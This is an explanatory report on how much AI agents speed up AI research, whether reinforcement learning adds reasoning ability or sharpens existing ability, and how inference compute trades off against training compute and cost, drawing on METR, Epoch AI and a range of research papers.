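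### Choosing questions and judging answers

No software can check a choice of research direction the way tests check a program. The team in the example would have to finish the experiment to learn whether the order of the texts matters, and might never learn whether another question would have been more useful.

One of the research tasks in METR's November capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, required models to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. This is a demanding standard, because a competent design can still be of no use to researchers who have already thought of something similar. Many proposals by people would presumably fail it too.

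In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is far from AI research, but the ability to judge arguments matters in the analysis phase, where a researcher has to decide which of several plausible explanations is best supported.

Poor judgment also limits what a larger budget can achieve. Suppose an agent writes 20 research plans, one of which is excellent. Writing all 20 is worthwhile if the agent can recognize the excellent one. But if its ratings are no better than chance, it will pick that plan only one time in 20, so the user pays 20 times as much as for a single plan and gets no better result on average.

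### Does any of this speed up AI research?

If agents do half of the small tasks, research might go much faster, or the finished work might just wait for people to make decisions. OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown, and running more experiments doesn't mean the company learned more.

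METR attempted a more direct measurement at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and analyzed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR was able to publish one measure, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast that score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before.

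The score had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, though according to the website Globaia, it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as one of them.

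The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Both the assessment and OpenAI's internal figures show that agents can be very valuable to a project without being able to carry it out alone.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

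Even the published part depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The case for lasting acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An earlier estimate, made before the latest internal models, was about 1.7.

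A doubling in overall progress would imply a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument starts from the two sources of progress, which are more training compute and better methods. If a is the yearly growth from methods and c the yearly growth from compute, progress goes at the rate a + c. For the total to double while compute grows as before, growth from methods has to rise to 2a + c, which is an increase by a factor of

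2 + c/a.

This factor is 2.5 to 3 if compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as methods. Cotra uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better methods need both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that treats the two as equally important, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so doubling the rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first and each later one takes more work.

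Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two imprecise estimates can agree by accident. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about its models, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research in which people struggled to answer similar surveys accurately.

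Anthropic's own index allows a rough check. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August took people no time, and nothing else changed, researchers would work about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the other 74% would also have to go more than seven times as fast. That may be possible, since Claude helps with most of it and newer models have arrived since August. But it would require very large gains in work that people still lead, including decisions that need the kind of judgment on which models did poorly in METR's tests. A smaller speed-up in labor could be enough if experiments depend more on ideas and less on computing power than Cotra's model assumes.

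The answer matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for when progress becomes twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the early warning threshold had already been crossed.

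## Does training a model to reason add ability or draw out what was there?

Training a model to reason does both, in proportions that depend on the task. On ordinary mathematics and programming problems, it mostly helps the model solve on the first try what its base model solves only occasionally. On problems the base model practically never solves, the usual training tends to fail completely, but training with partial credit or for much longer can produce a skill that the base model would not show in any practical number of attempts.

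### Rewarding what works

DeepSeek's open account of the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), begins with R1-Zero, a model trained directly from a base model without any human-written reasoning to imitate. Each training step went roughly like this:

1. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. Software compared each final answer with the known one, or ran test cases if the answer was a program. A right answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
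3. The software compared each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question.
4. It adjusted the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The third stage gives each attempt an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct format, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

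Over 10,400 of these steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Training did not reward length directly, but longer attempts presumably ended in right answers more often, so training made them more common. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped.

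Some of this growth can be wasteful. Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) trained models with 104 billion and a trillion parameters in a similar way, and found that answers kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already got right. In the smaller model, raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely raised the reward. One cause of the extra length was a training formula that gave longer answers more weight.

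### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem.

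An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 86% |
| Trained | 60% | 0.05% | 30% | 56% |

After training, the model succeeds much more often on A, where it already succeeded fairly often, and even less often on B, where it rarely succeeded. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it solves fewer problems when someone can check hundreds of answers.

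Yue and colleagues inferred that the training only sharpens a model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. They found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

Lucky guesses don't explain this pattern, though they are a concern on AIME. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On an easier set of word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of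 six. The AIME sample is tiny, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

A better objection is that the models may not have been trained enough. Most were small, and one of the coding models had trained for 832 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome. Tang and colleagues found that, at the trillion-parameter scale, pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They concluded that training first widens the range of problems a model can solve and then helps it solve them more reliably. They also think this training can't teach a model a mathematical concept that was missing from the base model's training data.

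A trained model can also learn useful things that its score over many attempts doesn't show. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 120 AIME problems. With 256 attempts, the base and trained versions scored about the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote everything except the tokens where the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. For those tokens, the hybrid used the trained model's choice.

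The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's single-attempt gain and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. So the training had taught the model some good decisions but also made its attempts more alike, which left some problems unsolved. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model wasn't, so the experiment doesn't show that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

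Part of the gain from training was easy to draw out of the base model. Forcing it to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at preset kinds of places cut accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, which this rule didn't reproduce.

### Problems the base model never solves

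Mathematics and programming are also the subjects best covered in base models' training data, so training them to reason has less to add there. In an early reply to the sharpening argument, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (ProRL, 2025) trained for longer and reported new abilities on tasks where the base model did badly, particularly puzzles with shapes made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a model learned a new strategy.

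Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen a solution. A version of Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 more training steps, after which the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

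This is strong evidence that training added ability in any practical sense. If the base model failed 12,800 times in a row, its average success rate was probably below 0.03%, so it would need thousands of attempts to succeed once. But the trained model needed partial credit to start learning, and many hard problems have no partial credit to give.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account so far of what a score of zero means. The researchers trained tiny models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They controlled how often the games showed a player switching tools at the right moment. When players switched in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch, and training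 made switching even rarer.

The skill turned out to be learnable with more training. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the one-in-232 level. The best predictor was the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. If a run has G groups of N attempts, and each attempt has a chance q of succeeding this way, the expected number is

G × [1 − (1 − q)^N].

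A run had even odds of learning the skill after about 35 successful groups. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, reaching 35 successful groups takes about 22,000 groups of 16 attempts. A test with 128 attempts would almost always miss such a skill, but R1-Zero trained on about 330,000 groups. The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe and may be very different for large models. Still, a big training run makes millions of attempts, so a zero on a pass@k test doesn't settle what training can teach.

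The skill also spread to new cases. Most runs learned to switch tools on all nine kinds of obstacle or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit from the other obstacles. "Drawing out what was there" describes this poorly, because the model had little tendency to switch on that obstacle before training.

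Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement with another experiment on small models. Their base models had learned arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Training on problems far beyond the base models' range didn't work. An answer counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't account for the gain.

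Findings on combining skills are more mixed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle solved larger puzzles using solution structures they hadn't seen. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five subproblems only if it had first seen examples of two-part chains. *OMEGA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy on most mathematics problems that required a new kind of strategy, even after training had greatly improved accuracy on familiar ones.

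For agents, much of the benefit of training seems to come from drawing out ability the model already had. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained an open model on simulated office work, and its success rate on a separate set of office tasks rose from 14.8% to 27.5%. The share of tasks in which it never opened the email inbox or the Slack chat fell from 74% to 41%. The model already knew how to open an inbox but often acted without looking. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a coding agent's failures were mostly near misses, with the median failed run passing 86% of the tests for the requested change. In work like this, a little more care can turn many failures into successes.

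### How much of the gain comes from writing more?

Reasoning models write much longer answers than the models they come from, so a comparison of their usual scores mixes the effect of training with the effect of extra tokens. In October 2025, Toby Ord, who also proposed the half-life model of agents' success, separated the two. Let B be the original model's score and R the reasoning model's, with b₀ tokens for a short answer and b₁ for a long one. The total gain is then

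R(b₁) − B(b₀) = [R(b₀) − B(b₀)] + [R(b₁) − R(b₀)].

The first bracket is the gain at equal length, and the second is the gain from the reasoning model writing more. Ord applied this to Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
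| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens, so Ord's result suggests that much of the progress requires extra computation each time the model is used.

The method assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already a finished chat model. If Anthropic made other improvements in between, they would inflate the gain at equal length, so correcting for them would strengthen Ord's conclusion. Ord also fitted a straight line to scores against the logarithm of token use. Scores can't keep rising that way forever, but with a curve that levels off, the extra tokens still accounted for more of the gain.

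People who give training more credit point out that reasoning models beat their predecessors even with thinking switched off. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used that comparison to attribute about half the gain to training. Ord replied that even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were about twice as long as its predecessor's, so the half attributed to training included some effect of length.

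A deeper problem is that the split depends on whether the training or the extra tokens are counted first. Ord's second bracket measures how much extra tokens help a model that has learned to use them. One could instead measure how much they would help the original model, B(b₁) − B(b₀). If they didn't help it at all, removing the training would eliminate all 34 points of the gain on MATH, while removing the extra tokens eliminates 28. The failed attempts to insert "Wait" into Qwen3-4B's reasoning suggest that an untrained model may make poor use of extra length, though that model was much smaller. The 82% is therefore a fair measure of how much the trained model depends on long answers, but it doesn't show that training contributed only 18%.

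Training doesn't always make an agent take more steps. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer*, the coding agent's median steps per task fell after training from 150 to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. The trained agent also solved some tasks that the original model had failed.

### Turning long thinking into quick answers

A developer can also train a model on the results of its own long thinking, so that it later needs less thinking to reach the same answers. The best-known early example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Its neural network learned to predict the moves this search selected, which in turn improved the search. By the end of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the program that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. With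 search, the new network reached 5,185, so much of the benefit still came from searching during play.

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar idea to written reasoning in a method called STaR. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning for common-sense questions, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. After several rounds, its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with about 37% when it had only seen worked examples in its prompt.

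DeepSeek did this on a much larger scale. For R1, it generated many answers, selected the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It also trained smaller models on R1's reasoning, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Imitating a stronger model had extended what the smaller model could do, but only by passing on abilities the teacher already had.

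A model can also learn from its own correct solutions. Tang and colleagues had their trillion-parameter model attempt each problem several times, kept the shortest correct solution, and had the model remove its redundant parts. They then trained the original base model on these shortened solutions and resumed reinforcement learning.

| Stage of training | Score on AIME 2026 |
|---|---|
| First round of reinforcement learning | 84.2% |
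| Base model retrained on shortened solutions | 88.1% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 92.5% |
| Final model, low effort (about 2,400 tokens) | 68.8% |
| Final model, medium effort (about 8,100 tokens) | 90.8% |
| Final model, high effort (about 20,800 tokens) | 91.4% |

At medium effort, the final model did almost as well as at high effort, with less than half the tokens. It also beat the first-round model, which had trained with four times the length limit. At low effort its score fell sharply, so it still needed longer reasoning for some of its ability. Some of the improvement came from the extra reinforcement learning, not just from shortening the solutions.

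Learning stalls if the model never succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods, including two designed to reward intermediate steps, failed on a task the base model never solved. All four worked on a version that the base model already solved about 20% of the time.

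One remedy is to have a model write new problems of suitable difficulty. The amount a model can learn from a problem it solves with probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when it succeeds half the time. But this measures only difficulty, so a system can fill its training with hard but pointless problems. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) describes one system whose performance declined after several rounds, and another whose problem-writer drifted into artificially complicated problems when its reward was based only on the solver's success rate.

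That second system did much better with a guide for the problem-writer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that the guided system solved close to 10% of 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved in 4 million attempts. Practice on easier problems can therefore help a model solve some problems that direct attempts do not.

All of this depends on reliable checking. In Go, the rules determine who won every game. Software tests are less reliable, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that faulty ones can corrupt every trajectory a model learns from. A model that trains on the research plans it rates highest will learn its own mistakes along with its good ideas.

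## How much thinking time equals a better-trained model?

A model trained with a tenth of another model's compute can often match it by using roughly 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. This tradeoff works only over a limited range, and mostly on problems the weaker model already solves occasionally. Whether it saves money depends on how heavily people will use the model and how soon a cheaper one will arrive.

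### Training and search in a board game

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, using a successor to the AlphaGo Zero method. After training, Jones could vary the number of positions a program searched before each move from one to 512.

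Jones then compared programs that played equally well on a 9×9 board. A program trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 15 times as much search to match the other's play. More training can replace search only until the search is down to one position.

Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggested that this is because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

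This also means the better choice depends on the number of games. Suppose the stronger program takes a million units of compute to train and one unit per game. A program with a tenth of the training takes 100,000 units to train and needs 15 per game to match it. The lightly trained program uses less compute in total for up to about 64,000 games, and more after that.

### How far the exchange goes

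Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) reran the Hex experiment and looked for similar tradeoffs elsewhere. In Hex, the amount of search needed to replace training depended on the level of play. Replacing 10 times more training took about 40 times more search among weak players, while replacing 40 times more training took about 13 times more search among strong ones. At perfect play, neither could replace the other, because the program needed both a large network and a large search.

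For language models, they estimated the following:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where software can cheaply check many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

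Using 100 times more training compute is about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, leaving out improvements in method. The top row excludes tasks that depend on particular facts, since a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned.

Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the bottom row. They had seen such large trade-offs between inference and training only in programming and formal proofs, and they extended the curve over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. The estimate also assumes that any number of attempts can be checked. When AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, could submit only ten programs per problem, replacing 10 times more training took about 28 times more inference.

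These estimates predate reasoning models, but a later comparison gave a similar rate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared how many tokens models needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those with a tenth as much training needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. That is close to Jones's 15, but the agreement may be partly luck, because language models with different amounts of training usually differ in other ways.

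Toby Ord wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times more inference often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times more initial training.

### The same total compute, spent two ways

A developer can spend a fixed amount of compute on a larger model or on a smaller model that thinks longer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much longer the smaller model can think for the same total compute.

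Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of a model's N parameters. Training on a token takes about six, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If the model trains on D tokens and writes T tokens over its lifetime, the total is

6ND + 2NT.

A model M times larger, trained on the same data, takes M times as much of both. Suppose the developer keeps the small model instead and multiplies its inference by k. The totals are equal when

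6ND + k × 2NT = M × (6ND + 2NT).

If R is the ratio of training tokens to inference tokens, D/T, then

k = M + 3R(M − 1).

The M is there because each token from the small model takes M times less compute. The rest is the training compute that the developer saved. (Snell and colleagues define R the other way up, as inference tokens divided by training tokens.) For a model ten times larger:

| Use of the model | R | How much more inference the small model gets |
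|---|---|---|
| Writes ten times as many tokens as it trained on | 0.1 | About 13 times |
| Writes as many tokens as it trained on | 1 | 37 times |
| Writes a tenth as many tokens as it trained on | 10 | 280 times |

The thinking budget is therefore very large for a lightly used model, but it shrinks with use to little more than the difference in price per token.

Snell and colleagues tested this on competition math problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a model about 14 times larger. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. The small model used its extra compute either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search with guidance from a reward model that rated each step. The researchers chose the settings that worked best for each level.

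The paper compared three amounts of use, from light to heavy, for which the formula gives the small model about 260, 63 and 16 times as much inference. The small model generally won on easy and medium problems, and it did best when it had few questions to answer. The larger model generally won on the hardest problems, where extra inference hardly helped the small one, and it did better overall under heavy use.

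The set-up favored the small model in some ways. The larger model gave a single answer with no extra thinking, although extra thinking would presumably have helped it too. The researchers also used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty, and they didn't count the compute used for the sorting.

The formula also describes the developer's choice rather than the customer's, because someone who rents a finished model can't redirect its training compute to thinking. If prices are proportional to model size, a customer who picks the smaller of two models gets only M times as many tokens for the same money, which is what the formula gives when R is zero.

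Later work found both larger and smaller effects. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on competition mathematics if a reward model guided its search well. It also found that the best search method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tried something similar on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, using debate, voting and self-correction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model never scored above 53% with these methods. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and used less compute than the small model's most elaborate setups. MMLU-Pro requires more factual knowledge than competition mathematics does, which may explain part of the difference.

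### Small models as software agents

In *Thinking Longer, Not Larger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer thinking could replace a larger model for fixing real software bugs. Their 32-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen2.5-Coder, could run on a single consumer graphics card. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that each model fixed.

| Model | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
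| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, prompted to reason | 28.0% |
| The same model after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 37.6% |
| The trained model with a budget of eight attempts | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 45.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% |

With eight attempts, the small model scored higher than its teacher, R1, and matched o1. Less than half of its 18-point gain, 8.4 points, came from the extra attempts. The other 9.6 points came from training on a stronger model's outputs, which also taught it to reason at greater length.

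R1 also uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a token from R1 takes about as much computation as one from the small model. The small model's advantage was its much lower memory use.

Ma and colleagues also compared results by difficulty on a sample of 100 bugs. Larger budgets raised the success rate on the four easier levels but slightly lowered it on the hardest. The hardest level had so few bugs that the drop could be chance, but Snell and colleagues also found no improvement on the hardest problems in their experiment.

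*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks and a stronger competing model. Agents had 12 hours to work on problems such as speeding up programs for graphics chips. Software scored every submission, so the best one could always be kept. The paper compared teams of ten agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, with single agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of five Sol agents, the teams did better on four of eight tasks.

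One task was to turn a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. A single Sol agent beat a single Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 out of 100, while five Sol agents, at about the same cost, scored 47.9. The cost match is approximate because the researchers priced Qwen by chip rental and Sol by what OpenAI charges per token.

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

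μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A weaker model whose average is 2.5σ below a stronger model's score can therefore catch up in about 100 attempts. If the gap is 3.2σ, it needs about 1,000. The exchange rate gets rapidly worse as the gap between the models widens. Sol's scores were high but varied little between runs, so it gained little from extra attempts, while the Qwen teams had more room to get lucky.

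Real scores don't follow the formula exactly, because many tasks have a maximum score and some runs fail completely. The formula also assumes that something can reliably pick out the best attempt.

How an agent spends its extra time matters too. On one machine-learning task, letting a Qwen agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes and worked for six hours each, the same total time, gained 5.4 points.

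In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) measured where small models fall behind. They compared two models from the same family, with 30 billion and 355 billion parameters, and gave each model one attempt at every bug in SWE-bench Verified.

| Estimated time for a programmer | 30B model | 355B model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62% | 77% |
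| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 36% | 68% |
| Over 1 hour | 2% | 36% |

If every bug were equally hard and a test could pick out the right fix, two independent attempts, each with a 62% chance of success, would fix a short bug about 86% of the time. Even under these generous assumptions, a long bug would need about 22 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, to reach 36%.

The researchers suggest trying the small model first and switching to the large one if it fails. In a simulation, this used 16.4% fewer chip-hours than the large model alone and fixed slightly more bugs, but the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6. The simulation used the benchmark's tests to decide when to switch. A programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests, so they would accept some wrong fixes from the small model.

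### Buy more thinking now, or wait?

Prices are falling so quickly that it is often worth considering waiting. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

How fast prices fall varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that token prices at a fixed level of performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about 3-fold a year on the 2024 AIME exam.

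If the price falls 13-fold a year, the number of months until it has fallen by a factor of k is

12 × ln(k) / ln(13).

| Extra spending needed for a result today | Wait until the same result costs the usual amount |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 100 times | 22 months |
| 1,000 times | 32 months |

Thinking ten times as long, if it works, gets a result about 11 months early. Suppose an analysis costs $1,000 with heavy thinking now and will cost $100 in 11 months. Paying now makes sense if having the result 11 months sooner is worth more than $900. It probably is for a bug that is losing customers, but not for tidying up old code.

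Individual new models can cut prices even faster. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra, then about two months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. At the average rate, a price cut that large would take about nine months. Someone planning to spend six times as much on thinking with an older model could have waited a few weeks instead, although nobody can count on such a release.

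The 13-fold figure applies only to scores that some model has already reached, so it can't be used to predict when models will produce results that none can produce yet. Benchmark prices may also fall faster than the cost of ordinary work, because developers have strong reasons to improve at well-known tests. But a newer model may offer more than a lower price, since McFadyen and colleagues found that recent models gained mostly in reach and reliability.

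Testing today's models with large inference budgets can also preview what later models will soon do for everyone at low cost. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that safety researchers use such tests to anticipate those capabilities.

### Do agents cost more as their tasks get longer?

Falling prices for a fixed result don't show how much the newest results cost. If agents can do longer tasks only because people spend far more on each task, their time horizons would be a misleading measure of what is affordable.

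Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raised this possibility in December 2025. He calculated each agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's time horizon by the time the task takes a person. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however long the agent runs.

Ord took the figures from a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grows with its budget. Every model had a range in which it was cheapest, and beyond that range further improvements became more and more expensive. At their cheapest, agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of what they could do, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350.

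Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that the trend in time horizons came partly from spending that couldn't keep growing. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, which was unusually expensive.

People cost more for longer tasks, so a higher AI bill for a longer task isn't a problem in itself. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this growth in cost from spending more and more for small improvements on the same task. It suggests that with better models, cost stays proportional to task length for longer tasks than before. If so, total spending can rise steeply while the AI cost of work that would take a person an hour stays the same.

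*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, a reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, tested this with METR's public data. On tasks close to each model's time horizon, successful attempts by recent leading models cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. Horizons doubled about every three months even when the reply counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of human pay.

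The two analyses differ mainly in how they calculate an agent's hourly cost. Ord divided the largest budget an agent could spend on any one task by the model's horizon. But the horizon also depends on the model's successes on much longer tasks, so the budget has to cover those too. In effect, Ord's method can divide the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. According to the reply, GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on a successful task of one to two hours, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10.

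The reply makes the stronger case about the cost of typical successes, but 3% of human pay is too low for the total cost. If half of all attempts fail and the failures cost as much as the successes, each success costs about 6%. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded, and that could easily cost more than the agent on work without automatic tests.

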